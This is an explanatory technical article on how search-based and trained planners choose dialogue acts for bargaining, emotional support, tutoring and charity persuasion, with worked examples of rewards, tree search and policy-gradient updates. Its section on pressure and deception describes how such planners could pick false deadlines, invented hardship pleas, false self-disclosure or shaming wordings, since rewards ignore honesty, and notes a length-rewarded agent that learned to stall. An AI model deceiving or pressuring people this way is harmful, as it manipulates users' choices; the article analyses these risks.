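# Lookahead search and trained policy networks as planners for persuasive and supportive dialogue

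## What does a dialogue planner decide, and what does it maximise?

A dialogue planner is the part of a conversational system that picks the next move, which a language model then puts into words. Researchers build planners for conversations that have a goal, such as settling a price, winning a donation or easing someone's distress. The planner chooses from a fixed list of dialogue acts, which are named types of move such as a question, a logical appeal or a price proposal.

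*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of human bargaining conversations, including one about a ten-year-old television. The seller lists the television at $275, and the buyer privately hopes to pay $192. The buyer opens at $150, and the seller comes down to $245, with free delivery if the buyer lives close by. A planner in the buyer's position might now choose between agreeing to the price, asking a question about the television, and proposing a counter price. If it picks the counter price, the language model receives the conversation so far and an instruction to propose a new price, then writes something like "The technology is old. Would you take $225 and still deliver?" The human buyer said much the same, and the seller accepted.

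When He and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error towards a higher score, to train the language model itself to bargain, the language deteriorated. Their three word-level systems each came to rely on a few stock sentences: the three most frequent made up 81.6% of everything one system wrote and 100% for the other two. When they trained the choice of act instead and left the wording to a separate component, the conversations stayed reasonably human. However, this separation can leave much of what the other person reads outside the planner's control. In some later systems, the act is only "propose a counter price", and the language model picks both the number and the sentence.

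### The conversation as a decision process

Two papers that recur throughout this subject use the Markov decision process, a five-part mathematical framework for describing choices made in sequence under uncertainty. They are *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023).

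- The state is the conversation so far.
- The action is the dialogue act that the planner picks.
- The transition is what happens next: the language model words the act, the user replies, and the longer conversation becomes the new state. The same act can draw different replies, so the transition is a matter of probability.
- The reward is a number that records how well things went.
- The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

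The planner tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current turn, r₂ for the next, and so on. With γ at 0.999, the value Deng and colleagues use, a reward seven turns away keeps more than 99% of its weight. With γ at 0.5 it would keep less than 1%. The discount factor is therefore one of the things that fix the planning horizon, the number of future turns whose consequences affect the choice.

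The state leaves out information that isn't in the transcript, such as the seller's lowest acceptable price or the real mood of someone seeking comfort. The planner has to infer these things from what each person has written.

For bargaining, Deng and colleagues take the reward for a finished deal from the sale-to-list ratio:

(deal price − seller's target price) / (buyer's target price − seller's target price)

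The seller's target is the listed price, which is $275 for the television. The buyer hoped to pay $192 and the two sides agreed on $225, so the ratio is (225 − 275) / (192 − 275), or 0.60. This means the buyer got 60% of the discount they wanted. Paying $275 would score 0 and paying $192 would score 1. Deng and colleagues also record 0 when the two sides fail to agree, the same score as paying full price.

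The best of the buyer's three options depends on a forecast of how the seller will react. Agreeing at $245 scores 0.36 for certain. If the seller will either accept $225 or walk away, the counter-offer is better only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 0.6. Asking a question adds a turn, and Deng and colleagues subtract 0.1 for each turn that ends without a result. That penalty is equivalent to $8.30 on this television, so (ignoring the tiny discount) a question is worthwhile only if it lowers the final price by more than that.

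The designer chooses the reward. He et al. tried rewarding the agent's own gain, an equal outcome for both sides, and the length of the conversation. The act-based system rewarded for length learned to stall. When it played the buyer, 42.4% of its utterances were questions, compared with 30.2% for the other models, and it tended to wait for its partner to submit the offer even after the two had agreed.

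### The simulated user and the judge

A planner needs thousands of replies to learn from or to compare, which is too many to collect from people. Researchers therefore use a user simulator, a language model prompted or trained to play the human partner. In Deng and colleagues' bargaining set-up, the simulator receives the item's name and description, the price the seller wants and an instruction to answer in one short sentence. Their simulated patient receives an emotion, a type of problem and a description of the situation. Their simulated student is told that it does not know the translation, although the underlying model knows Italian.

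A reward model then classifies the conversation, and a fixed rule turns its answer into a number. For emotional support, Deng and colleagues ask it whether the patient's issue has been solved and allow four answers: the patient feels worse (−1), feels the same (−0.5), feels better (0.5), or has had the issue solved (1). They sample the answer ten times and average the scores, since a single answer is noisy. If six samples were "feels better" and four were "solved", the score would be 0.7. The threshold for success is 0.5, the score for a patient who feels better but whose issue hasn't been solved.

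Often one backbone model fills most or all of the roles. In Deng and colleagues' main experiments, the same version of ChatGPT words the planner's moves, plays the other party and judges the result, while the planner is a separate network. Yu and colleagues also use a single model for these roles and have it propose promising acts. With such a design, the same error about how people respond can affect several roles at once. A model that overestimates the benefits of flattery could write flattering replies, simulate patients who warm to them, and then record that the patients feel better. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens, and how often.

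Deng and colleagues checked their simulator and their judge on 50 simulated conversations from each dataset. The judge's verdicts agreed well with human labels, scoring 93 to 95 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels. For the simulator, two annotators compared its utterances with those in the original human conversations. Over several turns, they found the ChatGPT user more natural in 36% of comparisons and the human in 18%, and called the rest a tie. But the annotators were judging fluency and fidelity to the assigned role, so a simulated seller could score well and still give way far more readily than a person would.

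### Working the choice out now, or storing it beforehand

Planners differ in when they run their simulations. GDP-Zero, by Yu and colleagues, uses tree search. On each of the planner's turns, it simulates many possible continuations from that point and compares them. A trained planner, such as PPDPP by Deng and colleagues, uses simulated conversations to train a small network in advance. In use, the network takes the conversation as input and returns an act immediately.

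A search planner therefore does its computation at every turn, while a trained planner does most of it before deployment. The search planner runs the simulator afresh for each decision to simulate the current user. The trained planner stops using the simulator once deployed, but its network retains what it learned from the simulator, including any errors.

### Four test settings and three measures

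Most of the evidence comes from four collections of human conversations, which supply both the lists of dialogue acts and the situations that simulated users play out.

| Dataset | Planner's role | Dialogue acts | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CraigslistBargain | Buyer | 11 | A deal, at a low price |
| ESConv | Supporter | 8 | Less distress |
| CIMA | Teacher | 5 | A correct Italian translation |
| PersuasionForGood | Persuader | 10 persuasion strategies in the original; 7 acts in Yu and colleagues' version | A donation to charity |

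The television example comes from CraigslistBargain, a dataset of 6,682 conversations in which paid online workers bargain over goods from real advertisements. He et al. set the buyer's private target at 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price. The eleven acts in Deng et al.'s version are greeting, asking a question, answering a question, proposing a first price, proposing a later price, hinting at a price by comparison, asking for confirmation, confirming, denying, agreeing to an offer and disagreeing with an offer.

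Liu, Zheng and colleagues introduced ESConv in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021). They trained online workers in basic helping skills and paired them with people describing a problem of their own. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 passed the training. The eight acts are question, restatement, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, reassurance, suggestion, information and "others". Liu and colleagues count a conversation as effective if the help-seeker's distress, on a scale from 1 to 5, falls by the end. Their paper reports 1,053 conversations, but later studies use 1,300. ESConv has become a standard resource, with 330 citations by June 2025 according to the review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026).

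*Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) finds two or more strategies in 17.7% of ESConv's supporter utterances, so a planner that chooses only one strategy per turn simplifies what skilled people do.

CIMA is a narrower dataset in which workers played teachers and students, with the students translating short English phrases into Italian. The teacher's acts are hint, open-ended question, correction, confirmation and "others". Its goal is the easiest to verify because the translation is right or wrong.

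*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) introduced PersuasionForGood, a dataset of 1,017 conversations in which one worker tries to persuade another to give part of their task payment to the charity Save the Children. Strategy labels are available for 300 of the conversations, and 54% of the people asked to donate did so. Yu and colleagues chose this setting partly because the money was real, so test subjects could decide honestly whether to give, whereas they would have to pretend to want to buy a second-hand television.

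Three measures recur in the results. Success rate is the share of conversations that reach the goal within a limit, which Deng and colleagues set at eight turns. Average turns is the mean number of turns taken to reach the goal, and lower is better. In bargaining, any deal counts as a success, so a buyer who accepts whatever the seller asks would score well on both measures. Deng and colleagues therefore also report the sale-to-list ratio.

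### Pressure, deception and ordinary persuasion

A coercive move gains agreement through pressure, for instance by inducing guilt, making a threat or inventing a deadline. Manipulative moves include all coercive moves, as well as deception and the exploitation of a person's weaknesses. Legitimate persuasion gives the other person true and relevant reasons and leaves them free to refuse. "The set is ten years old" is legitimate persuasion, even though it serves the buyer. "Another seller is holding one for me until noon" is manipulative if no such seller exists, and also coercive because the false deadline pressures the seller to agree.

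Many moves are close to the line between honest persuasion and manipulation. One buyer in CraigslistBargain pleads for a lower price because the item is for a very sick mother, whom the buyer has taken leave from work to care for. If the story is true, it is a reason the seller may weigh or ignore, but if the buyer made it up, it is a deception that plays on the seller's pity. A language model playing the buyer has no mother, so its plea is always false. The eleven acts don't distinguish a true plea from a false one, since the planner would have chosen "propose a counter price" either way.

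Self-disclosure is a gentler case from emotional support. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a supporter who says "I feel the same way!" and admits to not knowing what to say to strangers either. This is ordinary kindness between two people, but a model has had no such experience, and the comfort it gives someone who may be lonely depends on the false claim. The reply is deceptive but not coercive. Yu and colleagues dropped personal stories from their list of acts as unsuitable for a chatbot. Deng and colleagues kept self-disclosure, but their instruction is loose enough to allow an honest wording too.

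The name of a dialogue act is weak evidence of how fair the act was. Wang and colleagues' "emotion appeal" covers telling stories as well as arousing empathy, anger or guilt. A count of emotion appeals would therefore include both a truthful account of children in a war zone and a reproach meant to make someone ashamed to refuse.

The rewards do not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest or pressuring ones. Deng and colleagues' reward model assesses whether there was a deal and at what price, whether the patient's issue is solved, and whether the student translated the sentence correctly. It does not assess honesty or pressure. The fairness reward that He and colleagues tried measures how the two sides split the gain, regardless of how they reached that split. Yu and colleagues asked human participants whether the chatbot was manipulative, but in a survey after the conversation, and the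 search did not use their answers. In these set-ups, pressure lowers the planner's reward only if it worsens the outcome, for example if the simulated patient feels worse after being made to feel guilty or the simulated seller walks out over a bluff.

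## How does tree search choose the next move?

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a move by trying it repeatedly in simulation and averaging the results. "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling, and the tree records the sequences of moves tried so far. The method had great success in Go, where the rules fix the position that follows each move. Conversation has no such rules, so a dialogue planner has to sample the other person's reply from a user simulator.

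Earlier dialogue planners combined search with networks trained for the purpose. Yu and colleagues cite two examples from 2020. Jang, Lee and Kim used tree search to train a recurrent network, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues used separately trained networks to simulate the user and estimate progress. GDP-Zero prompts its backbone model instead of using such networks. Yu and colleagues had tried to build a classifier to predict the persuader's next act in PersuasionForGood, but its accuracy never exceeded 25%.

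### The search cycle in GDP-Zero

GDP-Zero chooses among seven acts: logical appeal, emotion appeal, credibility appeal, a question about the charity, a request to donate, greeting and "other". On each of its turns, it runs a fixed number of search iterations, ten in the tests with people. Each iteration has four steps, which Yu and colleagues call selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation.

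Each node of the tree stands for a sequence of acts, such as a logical appeal followed by an emotion appeal. The root is the real conversation so far. A leaf is a node from which the search has not yet tried an act.

Selection starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring act at each node until it reaches a leaf. The score is called PUCT, short for Predictor Upper Confidence Tree bound:

PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

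- s is the current node and a is the act under consideration.
- Q(s, a) is the average value found by earlier iterations that took act a at node s. An untried act has a preset starting value, Q₀, which was 0.25 in the tests with people.
- N(s, a) is the number of earlier iterations that took act a at node s, and N(s) is the total for all acts at that node.
- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the backbone model gives to the act before any simulation.
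- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Yu and colleagues use 1.

The first term favours acts that have done well in simulation. The second favours acts that the search has seldom tried, especially those to which the backbone model assigns a high probability. This second term shrinks as the search visits an act more often. Yu and colleagues print the formula without the prior, P. This is probably a mistake, since their algorithm computes the prior and stores it at every node but would have no other use for it. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the prior in the formula for a later conversational planner.

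The expansion step sets each act's prior. GDP-Zero prompts the backbone model 15 times for the next act, counts the answers, adds one to every act's count (add-one smoothing), and divides by the new total. If the model proposed a logical appeal nine times, an emotion appeal four times and a request to donate twice, their priors would be 10/22, 5/22 and 3/22. The other four acts would get 1/22 each. Without smoothing, their priors would be zero, and the search would be unlikely to try them.

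Evaluation produces the leaf value. The system takes the simulated conversation at the leaf and appends a line from the persuader: "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?" It then samples ten answers from the simulated persuadee and scores each one:

| Simulated answer | Score |
|---|---|
| No donation | −1 |
| Negative reaction | −0.5 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Positive reaction | 0.5 |
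| Donation | 1 |

The leaf value is the average of the ten scores. Three donations, four positive reactions, two neutral answers and one negative reaction would give 0.45. The added question is used only to compute this value, and the planned conversation continues without it. The value measures how the simulated persuadee would respond if the request came at that point.

The leaf value rises with positive reactions as well as donations, although Yu and colleagues describe it as the probability of success. Ten positive reactions with no donations average 0.5, the same as five donations and five neutral answers.

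Backpropagation carries the leaf value, v, back up the path to the root. For every act on the path, the search adds 1 to N(s, a) and then updates the average:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (v − Q(s, a)) / N(s, a)

On an act's first visit N is 1, so v replaces the starting value. After that, Q is the plain average of all the leaf values below the act. Yu and colleagues include a discount factor in their definition of the problem, but the update has none, so a promising answer three acts ahead counts as much as one straight after the next act.

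When the iterations are finished, GDP-Zero picks the act with the most visits at the root. Visit counts are steadier than averages, because an act can have a high average after a single lucky simulation. The search visits an act many times only if its average stays high. Ling and colleagues instead pick the act with the highest estimated value.

### Regenerated replies and the choice of wording

In the ordinary, "closed-loop" form of tree search, each node stores one outcome, which in dialogue would be one simulated reply. Suppose the first simulated persuadee answers a logical appeal by saying that she already works for another charity. Every later simulation of a logical appeal would continue from that unusual reply, so the act's average would depend on it.

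GDP-Zero uses open-loop search, in which a node records only the dialogue acts. Each time the search returns to a node, the system can write new words for the same act and sample a new reply. It caches up to k versions of the exchange (k was 3 in the tests with people), and once the cache is full, it picks one of them at random. The average value of an act therefore reflects several exchanges.

Yu and colleagues compared GDP-Zero's responses with those of the human persuaders, using ChatGPT as the judge. Switching to closed-loop search lowered the share of comparisons that GDP-Zero won from 91% to 88% with ChatGPT as the backbone model, and from 45% to 39% with Codex, an older OpenAI model. Regenerating replies helps when one is odd by chance, but it can't correct a simulator whose replies are consistently too favorable, because all three cached replies would have the same bias.

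The cache also supplies the reply the real user reads. For each cached exchange, the search keeps a running average of the leaf values reached through it. After choosing an act by visit count, GDP-Zero returns the cached wording of that act with the highest average, a step Yu and colleagues call response selection. The benefit of response selection is less certain than that of open-loop search. Removing it lowered performance by almost 5 percentage points with Codex but by only 0.1 with ChatGPT, a difference within the variation between runs.

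Response selection gives the planner some control over wording as well as dialogue acts. If the cache held both an honest and a shaming version of the same emotion appeal, GDP-Zero would send whichever led to better replies from the simulated user.

### Four iterations by hand

All the numbers in this example are invented. A persuader can make an emotion appeal or a logical appeal. c is 1 and Q₀ is 0. The search first opens the root, where the backbone model outputs the emotion appeal eight times out of 15 and the logical appeal seven times. With only two acts, smoothing gives priors of 9/17 (0.53) and 8/17 (0.47).

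| Iteration | PUCT, emotion | PUCT, logical | Path taken | Leaf value | Emotion: average (visits) | Logical: average (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Emotion | −0.10 | −0.10 (1) | 0 (0) |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.47 | Logical | 0.30 | −0.10 (1) | 0.30 (1) |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.63 | Logical, emotion | 0.50 | −0.10 (1) | 0.40 (2) |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.67 | Logical, emotion, logical | 0.10 | −0.10 (1) | 0.30 (3) |

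Both acts score 0 in the first iteration because neither has been visited. In this example, the tie goes to the act with the larger prior, the emotion appeal, and the simulated persuadee responds coolly to it. In the second iteration, the untried logical appeal scores 0.47, all from its exploration term, so the search tries it.

By the third iteration, the logical appeal scores 0.30 + 0.47 × √2 / 2, or 0.63. The search selects it again and generates a second wording. Because the logical appeal is no longer a leaf, the search also selects a follow-up, the emotion appeal, and evaluates the conversation there. The result of 0.50 raises the logical appeal's average to 0.40. The fourth iteration goes one act deeper and gets a low value, which brings the average back to 0.30.

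The search chooses the logical appeal because it has three visits and the next most visited move has one. The appeal's three cached wordings have values of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10, so response selection sends the user the second, which has the highest value.

In this example, the search passed over the emotion appeal because of one poor simulated reply. A longer search would have returned to it, since its score was rising, from 0.16 to 0.36. GDP-Zero's real searches are also short. The first of its ten iterations only opens the root, which leaves nine to divide among seven acts, so the estimates for many acts must rest on one or two simulated exchanges, or on none.

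### NRPA-GD and conversations played to the end

Rosin introduced the search method nested rollout policy adaptation in 2011. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to dialogue in a planner called NRPA-GD. Like GDP-Zero, NRPA-GD runs at every turn and needs no training beforehand, but it builds no tree and makes no estimate partway through a conversation.

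NRPA-GD searches by running complete rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the real conversation. In each rollout, it draws a dialogue act at random, has the language model write the system's words and the user's reply, and repeats this until the simulated user reaches the goal or the rollout reaches ten turns. A successful rollout scores 1 minus 0.001 for each turn, so success in four turns scores 0.996.

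Wang, Zhang and colleagues do not describe a separate reward for bargaining. If the same formula applies there, the price does not affect the score. In the television example, agreeing at $245 in three turns (0.997) would score higher than agreeing at $225 in four (0.996).

NRPA-GD starts with random acts and gradually favours those that appear in its best rollout. Every act has a weight, w(a), which a softmax function turns into a probability:

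P(a) = exp(w(a)) / z

Here z is the sum of exp(w(b)) over all the acts b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. After a rollout, the planner goes through the best sequence of acts found so far. For each act a in that sequence, it makes two changes:

- It subtracts α · P(b) from the weight of every act b, including a itself.
- It adds α to the weight of a.

The constant α is the learning rate. Each update raises the weight of a by α(1 − P(a)) and lowers the weight of every other act by α times that act's probability. For example, if two acts start with equal weight and α is 1, the favoured act gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.5, which raises the favoured act's probability from 50% to 73%. Two more updates in its favour would raise it to 82% and then 87%.

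In this version of the method, an act has the same weight at every turn, so if the best sequence opens with a greeting, greetings also become more likely later in the conversation. Only the stored sequence preserves the order of the acts.

The nesting works in levels:

- Level 0 plays one rollout and returns its score and its acts.
- Level 1 calls level 0 repeatedly, keeps the best sequence and updates the weights after each call.
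- Level 2 calls level 1 repeatedly. Each call returns the best sequence from a whole batch of rollouts, and level 2 updates its own weights from the best of these.

With ten iterations per level, level 1 plays up to ten rollouts and level 2 up to a hundred. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list ten iterations in their parameters but describe five when explaining the nesting, which would mean up to 25 rollouts at level 2. Either level can stop early if several iterations in a row bring no improvement. The algorithm returns the best sequence, and the system can use the first act in that sequence as the next move.

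### Keeping the best result or averaging them all

GDP-Zero averages every result it obtains for an act, whereas NRPA-GD keeps the single best one. An invented case from emotional support shows how far apart the two rules can be. Suppose the planner plays each of two sequences ten times:

| Sequence | Successes in ten rollouts | Turns when successful | Average score, counting failures as 0 | Best score |
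|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, reflection, reassurance, suggestion | 9 | 4 | 0.896 | 0.996 |
| Suggestion, suggestion, reassurance | 1 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.997 |

A planner that averages scores would open with the question, while one that keeps the best score would open with the suggestion, because the suggestion's one success was a turn shorter. Further failures after the suggestion would lower its average but leave its best score at 0.997, which only a higher score could replace.

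Wang, Zhang and colleagues point to the method's record on problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding a short route through a set of cities. Keeping the best result makes sense there because a route's length doesn't change. But the same sequence of dialogue acts can score differently each time it is tried. The simulated user may have replied unusually favourably, so the stored score can be higher than those acts would achieve on average. NRPA-GD reduces this problem by searching again after each real reply, although the user has already heard the first act by then.

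GDP-Zero chooses the dialogue act from visit counts and averages. It uses a maximum only for the wording, where it picks the highest-valued of up to three options.

Playing conversations to the end has an advantage over GDP-Zero's leaf value because the score is based on whether the simulated user's problem was actually solved, rather than on an inference from a hypothetical request. But the score also depends on every simulated reply along the way, any of which could be wrong.

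### Search planners published in 2026

Several planners from 2026 change who or what the search simulates. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's NRPA-GD by adding a portrait of the user to the simulator. Each portrait combines personality traits with a decision-making style, and GPT-5 turns it into a written description. For persuasion and bargaining, the simulated users also draw on a list of ways to resist, such as questioning a charity's credibility, stalling or pleading hardship.

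With these users, raising the number of iterations from 5 to 20 at level 1 increased the success rate from 72% to 91% in bargaining and from 75% to about 98% in persuasion. In emotional support, five iterations were enough for 100%. The search uses the portrait as an input, so a deployed system would first have to obtain one for each real user or infer it from the conversation.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research planner for agents that negotiate with each other repeatedly. Before each move, the planner generates five candidates, simulates the rest of the negotiation for each, and chooses the one with the highest simulated reward. A language model plays the opponent in these simulations, using the earlier negotiations to imitate the other side. When the opponent's reaction is uncertain, the prompt biases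 the model towards reactions that favour the planner. This encourages the planner to try new approaches, which is reasonable when the two sides will meet again and the planner can learn from a failure. In a single conversation with a person, the same bias would make the simulation too optimistic.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far simulation errors can distort a planner's estimate. They measure the error in each opponent move by total variation distance, the largest difference between the model's and the real opponent's probabilities for any set of responses. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the error in the estimated value is at most the sum of these distances over the opponent's remaining moves. If each distance is at most 0.05 and the opponent has four moves left, the estimate is off by at most 0.20. The bound grows with the number of simulated replies, though the actual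 error may be much smaller.

The planner by Ling and colleagues asks questions to identify which of 300 products or films a user wants, then commits to an answer. Its search uses a table of item attributes instead of simulated language. In each of 50 iterations, it looks up how a user who wanted a particular candidate item would answer a question about, say, its colour. Because the search never queries the language model that plays the user in the evaluation, it can't tune its choices to how that model tends to respond. The approach depends on having a table of attributes, and there is no such table for persuasion or emotional support.

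*From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) instead uses tree search to choose which of several language models should answer next. Its simulations run until the dialogue ends, and it picks the model with the highest estimated value.

Other researchers use search only to produce training data. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) runs tree search over eight support strategies, starting from 1,500 existing dialogues, and converts the results into training examples. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people change habits such as smoking. At each turn, the counsellor model writes several possible replies, and the system simulates up to five further steps after each one. GPT-3.5 plays the patient and scores the resulting conversations.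 Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies makes the counsellor more likely to produce the better one. The trained model then answers patients without search.

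## How does a trained planner choose the next move?

PPDPP, the trained planner by Deng and colleagues, uses RoBERTa-large, a language model much smaller than the chat models it directs. Researchers often use RoBERTa-large to classify text. In PPDPP, it outputs a probability for each dialogue act, and each act has a fixed instruction for the chat model. If it picks "use comparatives" in a negotiation, the chat model receives an instruction to propose a vague price by comparison with an existing one, and then writes the sentence.

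Training changes only the small network, which first learns to imitate people and then improves by trial and error with a simulated user.

### Imitating human conversations

In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to predict which act a human speaker chose at each turn. The training procedure measures its error with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log P(the act the human chose)

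The loss is 0.69 if the network gave the human's act a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave the act only 0.05. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the collection, which contains 1,040 cases for emotional support, 3,090 for bargaining and 909 for tutoring. Deng and colleagues go through the data ten times and keep the version that does best on separate validation cases.

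The loss treats every human choice as correct. A supporter's clumsy suggestion counts as much as a well-timed question because the loss doesn't depend on how the conversation turned out.

### Learning from simulated conversations

The second stage generates a new conversation from only the background of each case, such as the patient's situation. At each turn, the network picks an act, and ChatGPT writes it as a message, replies as the user and judges the result. The prompt for the simulated user doesn't include the act, so the simulated user responds only to the words.

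In emotional support, the conversation ends once the judge's average score reaches 0.5. In bargaining and tutoring, the threshold is 1, the highest possible score, so the judge must answer all ten times that there is a deal or that the translation is correct.

Sampling the judge repeatedly rather than once raises its F1 score on emotional support from 88.2 to 93.4. Deng and colleagues also trained a bargaining planner using one answer for the reward and ten for deciding when to stop. The resulting buyer obtained 26% of the discount it wanted, compared with 34% when the reward also used ten answers.

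The two role-playing models run at a temperature of zero, so each gives its most likely reply, and the same words at the same point should always get the same answer. The network is trained on many different cases, but its training covers few of the ways one person might react to the same sentence.

Each unfinished turn again costs 0.1, and the last turn earns the judge's average score in emotional support, whether the conversation succeeded or ran out of turns. The return for a turn, written Rₜ, is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end. The network then learns through a method called the policy gradient:

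θ ← θ + α · Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

- θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gave to act aₜ after conversation sₜ.
- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that act more likely.
- α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A positive return makes the act more likely in similar conversations, and a negative return makes it less likely. Deng and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, which would do the opposite. This is probably a slip, since the standard method they cite moves the weights towards higher reward.

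### One update by hand

This example uses invented numbers. A simulated patient is worried about losing a job. The network picks a question, then a reflection of feelings, then a suggestion. After the third turn, the judge's answers average 0.7, as in the earlier emotional-support example, and the conversation ends.

| Turn | Act | Judge's average | Reward | Return | Probability before | Probability after |
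|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 30% | 39% |
| 2 | Reflection of feelings | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 30% | 41% |
| 3 | Suggestion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30% | 43% |

The return for the first turn is −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.7, or 0.5. Discounting at 0.999 would change it by only about 0.001.

Suppose that the chosen act starts with a probability of 30% each time and the other seven acts with 10% each, that α is 1, and that the step applies directly to the acts' scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The update then has the same form as NRPA-GD's, multiplied by the return. At the third turn, the score for "suggestion" rises by 0.7 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.49, and each other score falls by 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. This raises the probability of "suggestion" from 30% to 43%.

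The learning rate is one millionth and the network uses the same weights for every conversation, so no single conversation changes it much. Deng and colleagues train on 1,000 simulated conversations of up to eight turns, so the network learns from at most 8,000 choices.

If the conversation had instead lasted eight turns and left the patient feeling the same, the last reward would have been −0.5. The first act's return would have been −1.2, and the update would have made all eight choices less likely.

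When a conversation succeeds, the method makes its useless acts more likely along with the useful ones. In the table, the opening question becomes more likely because the conversation ended well, even though the judge's first score was negative. Training can correct this only over many conversations, as better openings lead to higher returns and their probability increases more.

Even so, most of PPDPP's improvement comes from this second stage, reinforcement learning. The fully trained planner succeeds in 85% of simulated emotional support conversations, compared with 84% without the imitation stage and 73% with imitation alone. In bargaining, reinforcement learning got the buyer better prices but slightly fewer deals, as expected with a reward based on price.

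### What is left when a person uses it

Once trained, the network processes the transcript in a single pass (a "forward pass") and chooses a dialogue act, with no simulated user or judge. The system then looks up the instruction for that act, and the language model uses it to write the reply.

He, Liao and colleagues (2024) object in *Planning Like Human* that such a network predicts the next act from the history alone, without considering how the user might react in later turns. This is true when the network is used, but its training returns included later reactions, so it has learned something about what usually follows an act with simulated users in similar conversations. If a real person reacts unusually, their reply becomes part of the next input, but the network can't simulate what that person might do next.

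The results also depend on which language model writes the reply. When Deng and colleagues used Vicuna and LLaMA-2 to word the buyer's moves, the buyer got better prices but reached fewer deals than with ChatGPT. They suggest that ChatGPT compromises more readily.

### Low agreement with human persuaders

Yu and colleagues tried to predict the human persuader's next act in PersuasionForGood using supervised learning and reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning RoBERTa and the larger LLaMA, and by prompting ChatGPT. These methods reached 18–25% accuracy at best. Random guessing would have scored 14% if the choice was among the seven acts that GDP-Zero uses.

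They then simplified the task to a yes-or-no question, whether the persuader should now ask for a donation, and reached 74%. How good that result is depends on how often the persuaders asked. If they asked in a quarter of their turns, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 75%.

However, accuracy can be low because different persuaders make different choices. Suppose that, at the same point in a conversation, 40% of persuaders would make a logical appeal, 35% an emotion appeal and 25% a credibility appeal. Even a predictor given these exact shares could be right only 40% of the time. If all three appeals work equally well, a planner that always made the credibility appeal would match people's choices 25% of the time and bring in just as many donations.

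Yu and colleagues also doubt that the annotated conversations show the best strategies. A planner that persuades better than the workers in the dataset must sometimes choose differently from them, which lowers its accuracy at predicting their choices.

*Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that a trained planner can work in this setting. On PersuasionForGood, the trained planner PPDPP succeeded in about 75% of simulated conversations, compared with 46% for ChatGPT without a planner. The persuadee was simulated and the judge was an AI, so the result doesn't establish that the planner would persuade people.

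A planner's agreement with human labels is more informative when few acts are suitable. A tutor, for example, should usually confirm a student's right answer. Several responses to a distressed person may be reasonable, but a single human label records only one. In PPDPP's tests, imitation alone beat plain prompting in tutoring, 80% to 69%, but did slightly worse than plain prompting in emotional support.

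A planner that chose moves at random would also disagree with people, so low agreement does not show that a policy is good. Testing that requires measuring what happens after the policy's moves.

### A network and a search together

*Planning Like Human* introduces DPDP (Dual-Process Dialogue Planning), a planner that combines a trained network with tree search. It is named after the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, analytical one. The fast part is a RoBERTa-large network like PPDPP's, with a second output that estimates the expected total reward of each act. The slow part is a version of GDP-Zero's search.

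Training again has two stages. The first is offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded conversations without generating new ones. In their NRPA-GD paper, Wang and colleagues describe PPDPP as offline too, but its second stage generates new conversations throughout.

DPDP starts with the same human conversations that PPDPP imitates. The judge first scores every turn, and the training loss then weights each human choice by the rewards that accompanied it:

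loss = −Σ (total reward) × log P(the act the human chose)

A human act with a total reward of 0.8 therefore influences the network twice as strongly as one with 0.4, and an act with a negative total becomes less likely. The scoring also gives less credit for partial progress than PPDPP's does. In emotional support, "feels better" earns 0.1 instead of 0.5, so six answers of "feels better" and four of "solved" would average 0.46 instead of 0.7.

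In the second stage, two language models hold simulated conversations, and tree search chooses the planner's act at every turn. He and colleagues train the network on these acts and the rewards that follow them. For emotional support, they run five rounds of 100 conversations. Training a network to reproduce the results of a procedure that needs more computation is called distillation.

DPDP's second-stage update compares the actual return with the network's estimate. A return of 0.6 raises an act's probability if the estimate was 0.4 and lowers it if the estimate was 0.8. An act can therefore become less likely even after a successful conversation, which can't happen under PPDPP's simpler update when the return is positive.

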